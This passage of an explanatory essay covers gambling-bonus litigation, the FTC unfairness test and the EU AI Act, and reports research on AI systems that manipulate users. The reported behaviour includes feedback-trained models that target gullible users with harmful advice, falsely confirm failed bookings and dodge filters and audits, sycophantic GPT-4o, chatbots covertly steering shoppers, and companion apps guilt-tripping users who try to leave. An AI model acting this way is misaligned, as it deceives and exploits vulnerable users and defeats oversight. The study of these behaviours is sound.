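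The companies appealed, which put the main dispute on hold. *Keep DraftKings Suit In State Court, Baltimore Tells 4th Circ* (Steele, 2026) reports the city's argument to the federal appeals court in February 2026, and *DraftKings, FanDuel Seek Federal Court For Baltimore Suit* (Briseño, 2026) reports the companies' argument in March. Nearly a year after the city sued, no court had considered whether its allegations were true.

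### The unfairness test

Baltimore's ordinance bans "unfair, abusive, or deceptive trade practices". As the City of Baltimore (2025) explains, the ordinance follows Maryland's consumer protection law, under which courts should give weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret the federal ban on unfair practices. The federal test therefore matters even though the FTC is not involved in the case.

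Under the U.S. Code (2018), the FTC can call a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions.

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

The city's complaint instead mentions two older considerations, whether a practice injures consumers and whether it violates public policy. Since 1994 the federal statute has allowed the FTC to use public policy as supporting evidence but not as the main reason for its decision. A Maryland court may not consider itself bound by that limit, but the companies are likely to raise it.

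Suppose Sam loses $100 betting, deposits $200 to win it back and loses that too. He then stays away for three days. The bookmaker's model flags him as someone who chases losses, and the app gives him a $50 bonus bet. Sam uses it, deposits another $600 and loses it all.

Losing $600 is a substantial injury, and under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, even a small harm can be enough if it affects many people. Distress alone ordinarily isn't enough, though risks to health can be. The bookmaker could reply that Sam paid $600 for an evening's entertainment, or that he would have come back without the bonus. As with RTM's emails, an experiment could measure only the bonus's average effect, not its effect on Sam. Suppose the bookmaker has 10,000 customers marked like Sam and withholds the bonus from a random group of them. If those who get it lose an average of $100 more over the next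 month than those who don't, sending it to all 10,000 causes $1 million of losses.

Whether the benefits outweigh those losses depends on what a court counts as the practice. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 marked customers are chasing losses, and each loses an extra $500, for a total of $1 million. The other 8,000 enjoy the bonus, which is worth $10 to each of them, or $80,000 in total. The bookmaker sends the same bonus to 490,000 other customers, who enjoy it just as much, which adds $4.9 million in benefits. The losses exceed the benefits if the practice is sending the bonus to marked customers, but not if it is sending the bonus to all customers.

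| Practice | Extra losses | Benefit to other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Sending bonuses to the 10,000 marked customers | $1 million | $80,000 |
| Sending bonuses to all 500,000 customers | $1 million | $4.98 million |

The city would want the narrow definition, and the companies would want the broad one. The narrow one seems right, because a bookmaker could stop sending bonuses to marked customers and keep sending them to everyone else. The FTC also considers the cost of a remedy, which would be low here because the model has already identified the customers.

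The companies could also argue that heavy losers pay for better odds for everyone else, much as Dan's late charges paid for Ruth's sign-up bonus. If other customers got back the whole $1 million, the benefits would exceed the losses even on the narrow definition. Because the test compares totals, it is a poor basis for objecting that a few people in trouble are subsidising everyone else's betting. But the companies would need to show that the money reaches other customers rather than becoming profit.

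### Could Sam have avoided the loss?

The remaining condition is the hardest for the city to meet. Nobody forced Sam to bet, and he could have ignored the bonus, switched off notifications, set a deposit limit or closed his account. The FTC's policy statement says it does not bring cases to "second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions", and a bookmaker would argue that the city is asking a court to do exactly that in Sam's case.

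However, in the same passage, the FTC says it acts against a seller who "takes advantage of an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". Under this wording, if Sam's compulsion is an obstacle, a bonus timed to exploit it could be unfair even though the bookmaker didn't cause the compulsion. The FTC also lists "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers" among unfair practices.

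Its example is less helpful to Sam because it involves sellers who promoted fraudulent cures to people with cancer. According to a footnote, that case was mainly about deception, and undue influence is hard to define, so the FTC uses this power only against "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury. Another footnote mentions a dance studio whose sales teams wouldn't let customers leave the room until they had signed a contract, which is far more coercive than a text message about a free bet.

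Lenders once challenged an FTC rule against loan terms that, for example, let them take part of a borrower's wages without going to court. They argued that the FTC could not protect people from agreements they had entered into without deceit, coercion or hidden information. The D.C. Circuit (1985), a federal appeals court, upheld the rule. The FTC had found that borrowers couldn't shop around for better terms, because most lenders used the same ones, and that borrowers usually defaulted because of misfortunes such as losing a job. An injury can therefore be unavoidable even if the customer signed the contract. Sam's case is harder because his losses came from bets he placed, not from misfortune.

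Much depends on whose ability to avoid the injury counts. If the bookmaker chose Sam because he was unlikely to ignore a bonus bet, pointing out that most customers it didn't choose could ignore one is an unconvincing defense. In deception cases, the FTC already judges a message by how it would strike a reasonable member of the group the seller targeted. A court could apply the same idea to unfairness and ask whether people whom the model marks as chasing losses can reasonably be expected to stop.

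The unfairness test would also suit temporary weaknesses. Tseng (2025) observes in *Making Vulnerability* that the law often treats vulnerability as a status people either have or don't, but the unfairness test doesn't require such a status. Sam might be able to refuse a bonus in March but not in April, and a court could in principle consider only what happened in April.

In the same email, Fisher said she wanted to quit and asked for more credit. DraftKings could argue that she could have avoided the bonus by not asking for it. The city could answer that a request for credit from someone who says she wants to quit is a symptom of problem gambling. The city's answer is better, because the host had read the whole message. It would be much weaker against a company whose software had only noticed that a customer had not bet for three days.

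Baltimore might avoid the problem by relying on the word "abusive" in its ordinance. In federal financial law, a practice can be abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's inability to protect their interests. That describes Sam's situation better than "unfair" does, and it requires no separate proof that he couldn't avoid the loss. But betting is not a financial product under that law, so a Maryland court would have to decide whether to give the word the same meaning.

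### Why deception is easier to prove

A seller deceives customers by misleading them about something that matters to their decision. To find deception, a court doesn't have to weigh harms against benefits or ask whether the customer could have resisted. Under Maryland law, the city doesn't have to show that the practice misled anyone.

DraftKings and FanDuel called some of their introductory offers "risk-free" bets, then renamed them after bad publicity. Baltimore says the newer names are also misleading, and that the companies hide important terms in small print and behind links. The city could win on this point without proving that either company targeted anyone. But the companies could then rewrite the small print and keep sending bonuses to people like Sam, who already knows what a bonus bet is.

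The FTC's reluctance to use its unfairness power also has a history. In the 1970s it used the power against what it saw as violations of public policy, which alarmed Congress. By the FTC's account, it almost entirely avoided the power in the 1990s, when unfairness became "the theory of last resort". Herrine's *Unfairness, Reconstructed* attributes the FTC's focus on deception to a belief that markets generally correct themselves, so that consumers mainly need accurate information and competing sellers.

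FTC officials have disagreed about that belief. In a 2022 speech, one official called it "simply illogical" to expect people to understand the implications of a digital economy built on massive data collection. More recently, Mufarrige said of the agency's work under Chairman Andrew Ferguson that individuals and families, not government, know which products are best for them. An FTC that takes Mufarrige's view is less likely to bring Sam's case, although it might still act against misleading small print.

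Cases about dark patterns avoid much of this disagreement. The FTC accused Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, of using confusing buttons that led players to buy things by accident. It accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime, its paid membership, without their clear consent and then making it hard to cancel. Both companies settled. The FTC argued that customers had not agreed to pay, whereas Sam agreed to every bet. The FTC therefore didn't have to show that customers were unable to resist, or that either company had singled out vulnerable people. Experiments suggest that dark patterns work on people of every age and income.

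### Other lawsuits and new rules

Baltimore's suit is one of several of its kind. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a case in which two gamblers are suing DraftKings, FanDuel and five named VIP hosts. They accuse the hosts of feigning friendship and using gifts and credits to keep them betting. *FanDuel and DraftKings move to dismiss Philadelphia gambling addiction lawsuit* (Dawson, 2026) reports that the companies asked a Philadelphia court in July 2026 to dismiss a suit over two gamblers' addictions. Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges* covers a proposed class action in Massachusetts, which alleges that DraftKings uses AI to identify vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose and then sends them promotions.

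Philadelphia has also investigated DraftKings, and the company responded by asking a federal court to stop the city from enforcing its consumer protection ordinance (Dawson, 2026, *DraftKings files federal suit to block Philadelphia consumer law*). Cities can evidently move faster than states or the FTC, but they have to defend their authority to act before they can argue about bonus bets.

State and federal rules on personalised prices have concentrated on disclosure. A 2025 New York law generally requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the same subject. *Fine Print for Every Price* (Truth on the Market, 2026) explains that the statement concerns cases in which customers reasonably expect that a price will not depend on their personal data. Disclosure helps a shopper who can then check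 the price elsewhere, but it would do little for Sam, who already knows that the bookmaker is aware of his losses.

### The free speech objection

Any rule against sending Sam a bonus must also comply with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects advertising, though less strongly than political speech. Under a 1980 Supreme Court test, the government may restrict truthful advertising for a lawful product only if it has a substantial interest in doing so, the restriction directly advances that interest, and it goes no further than necessary. The First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, so regulators have another reason to prefer deception cases.

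The companies' best precedent is probably a 2011 Supreme Court decision about drug marketing. Vermont had restricted the use of pharmacy records that showed which medicines each doctor prescribed, because drug companies used them to tailor their sales pitches. The Court struck the law down, holding that a state may not burden speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. A law that stopped bookmakers from using betting records to choose whom to send promotions would look rather similar.

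One good reply is that Vermont was worried about doctors, who are trained professionals and can judge a sales pitch for themselves, while a rule about loss chasing would protect people whose judgement is impaired. Another is that a bonus bet is more than speech, because the bookmaker puts credit into the customer's account. A state could ban the credit without restricting what the bookmaker says. But that ban would not affect a notification like the one in Baltimore's complaint, in which DraftKings reminded a customer that his biggest payout of the week was $50 and told him to bet now.

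A narrow rule is more likely than a broad one to survive a First Amendment challenge. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that the federal government couldn't ban broadcast advertising for private casinos in places where the casinos were legal. A rule that only banned bonuses to customers whom the bookmaker itself had marked as chasing losses would leave nearly all gambling advertising alone. The state would still have to prove that the rule reduced harm. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which some marked customers got bonuses and others didn't, and the companies are the ones in a position to run it.

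## Language models that learn which users are susceptible

A language model can learn, without being told to, to pick out gullible users and give them worse advice than everyone else. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users. The DraftKings host had to read Kavita Fisher's email before adding $500 to her account, whereas a chatbot processes everything its users write, including about their debts, cravings and loneliness.

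### Training on approval

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The ratings are free and measure something the company cares about, so it has good reason to train on them. Williams and colleagues studied what a model learns from such training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well nearly all the time, and repeated four steps.

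1. The model replied to a large number of simulated users.
2. A second language model played those users and rated the replies.
3. Training made replies like the well-rated ones more likely, and replies like the badly rated ones less likely.
4. The updated model went back to the first step.

Some simulated users described a temptation, such as drug use, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Others asked for help with a booking, advice on whether to try something harmful like smoking, or an opinion on politics.

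Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapist encouraged drug use, theft and violence when users wanted encouragement. When the booking software failed, the assistant told users that the booking had gone through, because they gave poor ratings when told of an error and couldn't see what had happened. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

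A thumbs up records how someone feels at the moment of reading. Williams and colleagues list this short-sightedness among the reasons real ratings could be misleading training data. A person with a strong present bias may approve of being told "go on, you deserve it" and regret it a few days later, but the training data contain only the initial rating.

### Two users in a hundred

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy because many people appreciate hearing a hard truth. The researchers therefore made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that a harmful answer could win their approval. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the text for the others implied that they made their own decisions.

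Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and still gave everyone else suitable advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller percentages. It also persisted when the text no longer described these users as gullible, so the model could evidently use other differences to tell the two groups apart.

An example with invented numbers shows why training leads to this behaviour. Out of 1,000 users, 20 are gameable. Independent users approve of sound advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 5% of the time, while gameable users approve of them 30% and 90% of the time.

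| What the model does | Approvals from 980 independent users | Approvals from 20 gameable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 784 | 6 | 790 |
| Encourages everyone | 49 | 18 | 67 |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 784 | 18 | 802 |

Treating the two groups differently brings only 12 more approvals per 1,000 users. A manager would hardly notice that increase on a chart, but training still pushes the model towards treating the groups differently. The shoe shop's software found Joan in a similar way. Few direct measurements had supported the argument that software can come to exploit people without anyone intending it. This experiment provides some, though its users are artificial.

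### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour barely declined. The model did better on standard safety tests, however, so a company that relies on those tests could wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked.

They also had another language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was clearly the best. In the booking task, filtering made the problem harder to spot. The assistant stopped reporting bookings that didn't exist and more often steered users away from booking at all, which the filter let through. A traveller soon discovers that a ticket is missing, but may never suspect that the assistant mentioned the weather to hide a software fault.

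Ordinary testing missed the targeting too. On public tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original, as expected, since the tests contain few of the cues that set off the bad behaviour. Reading conversations at random isn't much better. An auditor who reads 50 of them has a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user, and otherwise will probably see one or two odd replies among dozens of good ones.

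The researchers also let a model write out private reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Williams and colleagues warn that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer, so it can't settle whether the model "intends" anything. The finding does suggest that a company shouldn't be reassured when a model's reasoning sounds kind.

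### What simulated users cannot show

This experiment does not show how many real people would give a thumbs up to advice that harms them, or how clearly they would reveal themselves. A language model wrote the gameable users' backgrounds, and real people are less clear-cut. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four settings, the advice on trying something harmful, was unrealistic. The gameable users were gullible or dependent, which is not the same as being impulsive, and the model was trained to win users' approval rather than to make sales.

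The researchers reply that their result needs only a small minority of real users to give this kind of feedback, which is easy to believe. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large. They also cite separate research by Wen and others, in which training on real people's ratings led models to convince those people of wrong answers. That supports the general claim that models learn to game human judges, but it doesn't test whether they target susceptible users. A model usually has no information about the person paid to rate it, whereas a chatbot's user may have been confiding in it for months.

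Properly testing the targeting would require training a model on real people's ratings of potentially harmful advice, which the researchers did not do, citing cost and ethics. Their work therefore shows that this kind of training can produce selective harm, but not how often this happens in products people use.

### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem appeared in a real product, ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for a model that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The company began withdrawing the update three days after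 releasing it.

OpenAI had not set out to make anyone impulsive. One cause was that it had given too much weight to immediate thumbs-up signals, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports. Williams and colleagues had simulated something close to this.

The GPT-4o case supports the first half of the experiment, in which training on approval makes a model too agreeable, but it is not evidence for the second half. The fault was in the model's default personality, so all sorts of users encountered it and complained. If the update had flattered only two users in a hundred, fewer people would presumably have complained, and later, and some of those users might have liked the flattery.

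OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is a better measure than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which capture immediate reactions, but users may be satisfied in the long term and still be dependent on the model.

### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

A shop that uses a language model as a sales assistant can instruct it to sell. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured the effect of such an instruction. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored.

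Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest chatted with one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed biased and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column below gives the average share of a participant's guesses that were right, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

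| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

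Chatting by itself made little difference, and the gap between the first two rows is small enough to be chance. Instructing the model to persuade led about half of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book to pick a sponsored one. Only 22% of them reported noticing any steering.

The warning and labels had no statistically clear effect on what people chose. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a label marks a product as sponsored without showing that the chatbot's whole argument is part of the promotion. A shopper can discount praise for a book labelled "Sponsored" more easily than the mild doubts the chatbot raised about the book next to it.

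The models praised nearly all the sponsored books warmly and often tied them to the reader. They attached caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence or two. They rarely made outright false claims. Casting doubt on the other books seems to have mattered most. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more caveats and flatter descriptions of the rivals, followed by conversations with more personalisation. The researchers didn't vary these techniques experimentally, so the models may have used them more with readers who were easily led.

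The sponsored books were a random selection, so steering participants towards them did not leave them with worse books on average. Before learning about the sponsorship, participants could swap their book for a dollar, and about a third kept the book whichever system they had used. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book, and hardly changed in the search group. Most of those who had kept a book after a chatbot steered their choice therefore still kept it once they knew. Arrington would take this as a sign that the desire was their own, while Crisp would ask about the one in seven who changed their minds.

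*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats part of an earlier study of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative when their instructions gently favoured it. The new study ran the test on twelve models and also looked for ways customers could avoid these recommendations. A request for a table, about thirty tokens (word fragments) long, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models.

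This is an easy and useful defence for someone who suspects the assistant. But few of Salvi and colleagues' participants did, and someone buying shoes at midnight probably won't want a table. Poor answers won't reveal the advertising either. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing models to insert ads into their replies lowered their scores on certain standard tests by only about 2%. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites an earlier finding that users often fail to recognise personalised ads in chatbot answers, and sometimes prefer answers with undisclosed ads.

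None of these studies sorted people by impulsivity. Salvi and colleagues also chose the sponsored books at random, whereas a real seller would promote whatever the customer seemed most likely to fall for. They expect that such targeting could make the effect stronger. However, their participants had little at stake and might resist more if a chatbot were steering them towards a mortgage.

### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

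Companion apps offer an artificial friend, partner or confidant, and many earn more the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a friend, which lets the software detect that they are about to leave. In three sets of real conversations, 11% to 23% contained a farewell. The rate rose with the length of the conversation and passed 50% among the most engaged users.

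To audit the apps, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps. On five of them, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative by the researchers' definition, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, some hinted at a secret or a selfie, and some described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

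The figure for Flourish shows that a companion app can do without such replies, but the other figures don't show that the companies asked for them. Users create many of the characters on apps such as Character.ai, and a model imitating a clingy partner may produce clingy lines without being instructed to keep customers. De Freitas and colleagues treat the replies as a design choice, which is fair in the sense that a company can read its own chatbot's farewells and change them. This is another example of what Klenk calls careless influence.

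The researchers then tested whether the replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and choose a farewell message. Participants could leave immediately afterwards or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
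| "Grabs" the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Protests at not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained much of the extra engagement after the hint, while the other replies drew short, irritated messages. Enjoyment didn't explain the increase. Among the people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, including one who assured Jessie that she had been "more than enough".

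An extra minute and a half isn't a serious harm, and a human friend might well say "one more thing" at the door. The participants were paid and didn't know Jessie, so we can't tell from the experiment how the same words would affect a lonely person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year, which is the case that worries people. The effect on such a user could be much larger, or they might have stayed up talking anyway.

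Companies also have a commercial reason for restraint. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that these tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, especially when the language was needy or coercive. In the Jessie chats, the hint about one more thing caused much less resentment and kept people in the conversation longest, so a company that measured both would probably keep using it.

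### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since extended them to other countries. Snyder writes in *Advertising in AI Chatbots* that OpenAI's biggest rivals presented themselves as ad-free and attacked chatbot ads in Super Bowl commercials. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, labelled ads appear on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, usually below an answer. OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, and it identifies these accounts partly by predicting age from things like usual hours of use and topics of conversation.

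The system chooses ads by "expected relevance and outcomes". It always uses the current conversation. If a user has personalised ads switched on, it can also use past chats, stored memories and the ads the user has clicked or hidden. Advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks, not the conversations.

However, advertisers can supply their own data. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes how the news site 404 Media bought two ads to see how the targeting worked. Advertisers can describe the conversations in which they want their ads to appear, and can upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising codes. To target the people on a list, an advertiser needs at least 25,000 of them to match ChatGPT users.

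OpenAI says personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that the company's European privacy policy requires consent for ads based on past chats. "Generic" ads need no consent, and can use the topic of the current chat, the user's location, device type and the time of day. An ad for shoes could therefore be shown to people discussing shoes at midnight and still count as generic.

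### Whom the exclusions protect

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), in the version of 20 November, keep ads out of many kinds of conversation, including those that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or reveal someone's grief, loneliness, relationship distress, unstable housing or serious financial hardship. They also keep ads out of discussions of gambling and ban betting ads altogether, so RTM could not have got a free bet through a ChatGPT ad.

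The list covers temporary situations as well as fixed groups. Software that looks for loneliness in a conversation will make many mistakes, but each one costs the company little, as withholding a free bet does.

The exclusions apply to conversations, though, and a person's troubles can continue after a conversation ends. Someone might discuss unpaid bills on Monday and ask about sofas on Tuesday. As the policy is worded, Tuesday's chat could carry an ad for a loan, unless OpenAI has other safeguards. The company allows approved American advertisers to promote credit cards and personal loans, case by case. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that the ad rules had changed four times since March.

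Uploaded lists create another gap. A card issuer could score its own customers, pick out 100,000 who tend to forget bills, as Dan does, and upload their email addresses. ChatGPT's software would not need any information about that weakness. An OpenAI spokesperson correctly told Cox that being on a list does not by itself cause an ad to appear, but Dan would still have reason to worry.

The exclusions don't mention impulsivity itself. OpenAI bans ads for health products that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions", but its section on financial services has no similar wording. It also has a general ban on ads that "exploit users to obtain money", but this is listed under scams, alongside impersonation and guaranteed returns. The standards for ad content don't cover countdowns or other time pressure, so Joan's clock, which is accurate, would probably be allowed.

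In an early outside study of who sees ChatGPT's ads, Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 simulated accounts. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that lower-income users were more likely to get ads. Poorer people will tend to see more ads anyway, because a more expensive subscription removes them. Users of the Free plan can also switch ads off, but they then get fewer messages and features.

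*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a count by the marketing software firm SE Ranking, found ads on 28.7% of its healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.6% in Google's AI Mode. These ads may comply with the rule on health conversations, because it protects people who disclose a sensitive condition, and someone comparing electric toothbrushes hasn't disclosed one.

### Testing the promises

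In January 2026, before ChatGPT began showing ads, US senator Ed Markey asked OpenAI how it would protect users from manipulation and exploitation. The company's main assurance is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It says that ads run on separate systems, that advertisers can't shape or rank answers, and that it doesn't optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT.

If OpenAI keeps this promise, the evidence from the book experiment is fairly reassuring. Showing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions, had little effect, but the effect was large when the model that answered questions also had a sales target. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest rules that separate recommendations from commercial goals, and independent audits of the instructions that companies give their models.

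An outsider could test whether a chatbot's answers are kept separate from its advertising by asking the same shopping questions from many accounts with ads and many without, then comparing how often the answers favour current advertisers. This would take hundreds of trials because answers vary between attempts. The test would not detect any influence that affected both kinds of account equally.

The promise covers ChatGPT's ads but not an assistant that a shop builds for its own website, where the seller writes the instructions. Whatever general rules their developers had, all five models in the book experiment promoted sponsored books when told to. The researchers found no significant differences between the models, even when the instruction was to hide the persuasion.

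Measuring how often a model recommends a sponsored product doesn't show whether it presses harder on people who find it difficult to refuse. To test this, an auditor could borrow a method from Williams and colleagues, who compared a model's replies to two almost identical users. Two simulated customers would ask a shop's assistant about the same shoes with the same budget. One would mention that she usually buys things late at night, and the other that she likes to think for a week before buying. If the assistant urged only the first to order tonight over many repetitions, the auditor would have good evidence of targeting.

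An audit that found no problem would prove less, because the assistant might respond to a cue the auditor hadn't thought of, such as short messages or spelling mistakes. Williams and colleagues recommend carefully inspecting conversations of the kind the model trained on, since those contain the cues it learned from. Usually only the company that trained the model has those conversations.

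## The European AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The European Union's AI Act might forbid a shop's chatbot from pressing hardest on the customers who find it difficult to refuse. Article 5 lists uses of AI that are illegal throughout the EU, and two of its bans are relevant. Article 5(1)(b), the vulnerability ban, covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Article 5(1)(a), the manipulation ban, covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques on anyone. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

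The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Meta, 7% of 2024 revenue would be roughly $11 billion, while its staff expected penalties of at most $1 billion over scam ads. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left both bans unchanged and added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

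The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the two bans. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the bans authoritatively.

### Whose vulnerability counts

The Act doesn't define vulnerability. The Commission interprets it to include any cognitive, emotional, physical or other susceptibility that affects people's decisions, but the ban covers only vulnerabilities that result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

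Vulnerability due to age covers both children and older people. The Commission gives the example of a game that uses AI to study each child's behaviour and gives out unpredictable rewards to keep the child playing. The weaknesses the game exploits include lack of self-control and a liking for instant gratification, which together are close to impulsivity. The vulnerability ban can therefore protect an impulsive 15-year-old from a technique that it allows a company to use on an impulsive adult.

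Disability means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, combined with other barriers, stops someone from taking a full part in society.

A "specific" social or economic situation means a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty. The Commission accepts that some temporary situations, including unemployment and over-indebtedness, may count. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can be lonely. OpenAI's advertising policy is broader here, since it keeps ads out of conversations that reveal loneliness or grief.

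A company can't avoid the ban by targeting postcodes that correlate closely with poverty. But the Commission says the ban doesn't apply to targeting based on wide-ranging data such as a person's phone model, the size of their city and how much they travel. This could leave a gap, because many weak clues may together identify poor people as accurately as a postcode does.

### Distortion and harm

To materially distort behaviour, a system must substantially influence people, leading them to do something they would not otherwise have done. Unlike the manipulation ban, the vulnerability ban does not also require the system to appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, because the Commission assumes that people in the listed groups are already less able to make such decisions.

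Neither ban requires intent. The Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques because these win good ratings from people. Williams and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken suitable precautions.

An uplift experiment could provide evidence of distortion. In the invented example above, a countdown raises the share of impulsive shoppers who buy from 6% to 18%, so two-thirds of those buyers would not have bought without it. But an honest price alert also raises sales, so a regulator would still have to show that the countdown did more than inform or persuade. Regulators normally consider the average person in the targeted group, but if the manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider its effect on one individual instead.

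Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small, short-lived harms matter more if they happen often. But the effect on each individual must be significant, so a company that makes a million people lose €5 each would probably not break either ban. The FTC, by contrast, can treat a small harm to many people as substantial.

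The ban also requires a plausible link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. A regulator can act before anyone is hurt, but it should consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what the company did to prevent it. A company isn't responsible for harm from causes outside its control that it could not have foreseen, such as a user's depression after events in their private life.

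### Lawful persuasion

The Commission describes persuasion as open influence that gives people accurate information and leaves them free to judge it. Manipulation is usually covert, often exploits biases, and tends to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense. This account combines Susser and colleagues' concern about hidden influence with Brenkert's about unfair advantage. But the manipulation ban can also cover techniques that people notice and still can't resist, so a company can't always protect itself by disclosing its techniques.

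The Commission's examples from advertising, finance and entertainment include these.

| Lawful | Banned if significant harm is likely and the other conditions are met |
|---|---|
| Recommending products based on users' preferences, with transparent algorithms and user controls | Secretly inferring consumers' emotions, and offering products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy |
| Using a client's age or economic situation to provide loans that support vulnerable clients and comply with other laws | Advertising predatory financial products to people in low-income postcodes who are in a dire financial situation |
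| Suggesting songs that suit a listener's mood, without too many depressing ones | Targeting older people with unnecessary insurance or deceptive investment schemes |

The example about emotions is similar to Joan's midnight countdown, because both sellers wait until the customer is least likely to refuse. But the shoe shop offers Joan a lower price and doesn't need to infer her emotions.

The harm requirement also exempts well-meant influence from the ban. The Commission would allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, since the benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. The shop's advice to wait therefore also falls outside the ban, even though it counts as manipulation on the stricter reading of Susser and colleagues' theory.

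### An impulsive shopper

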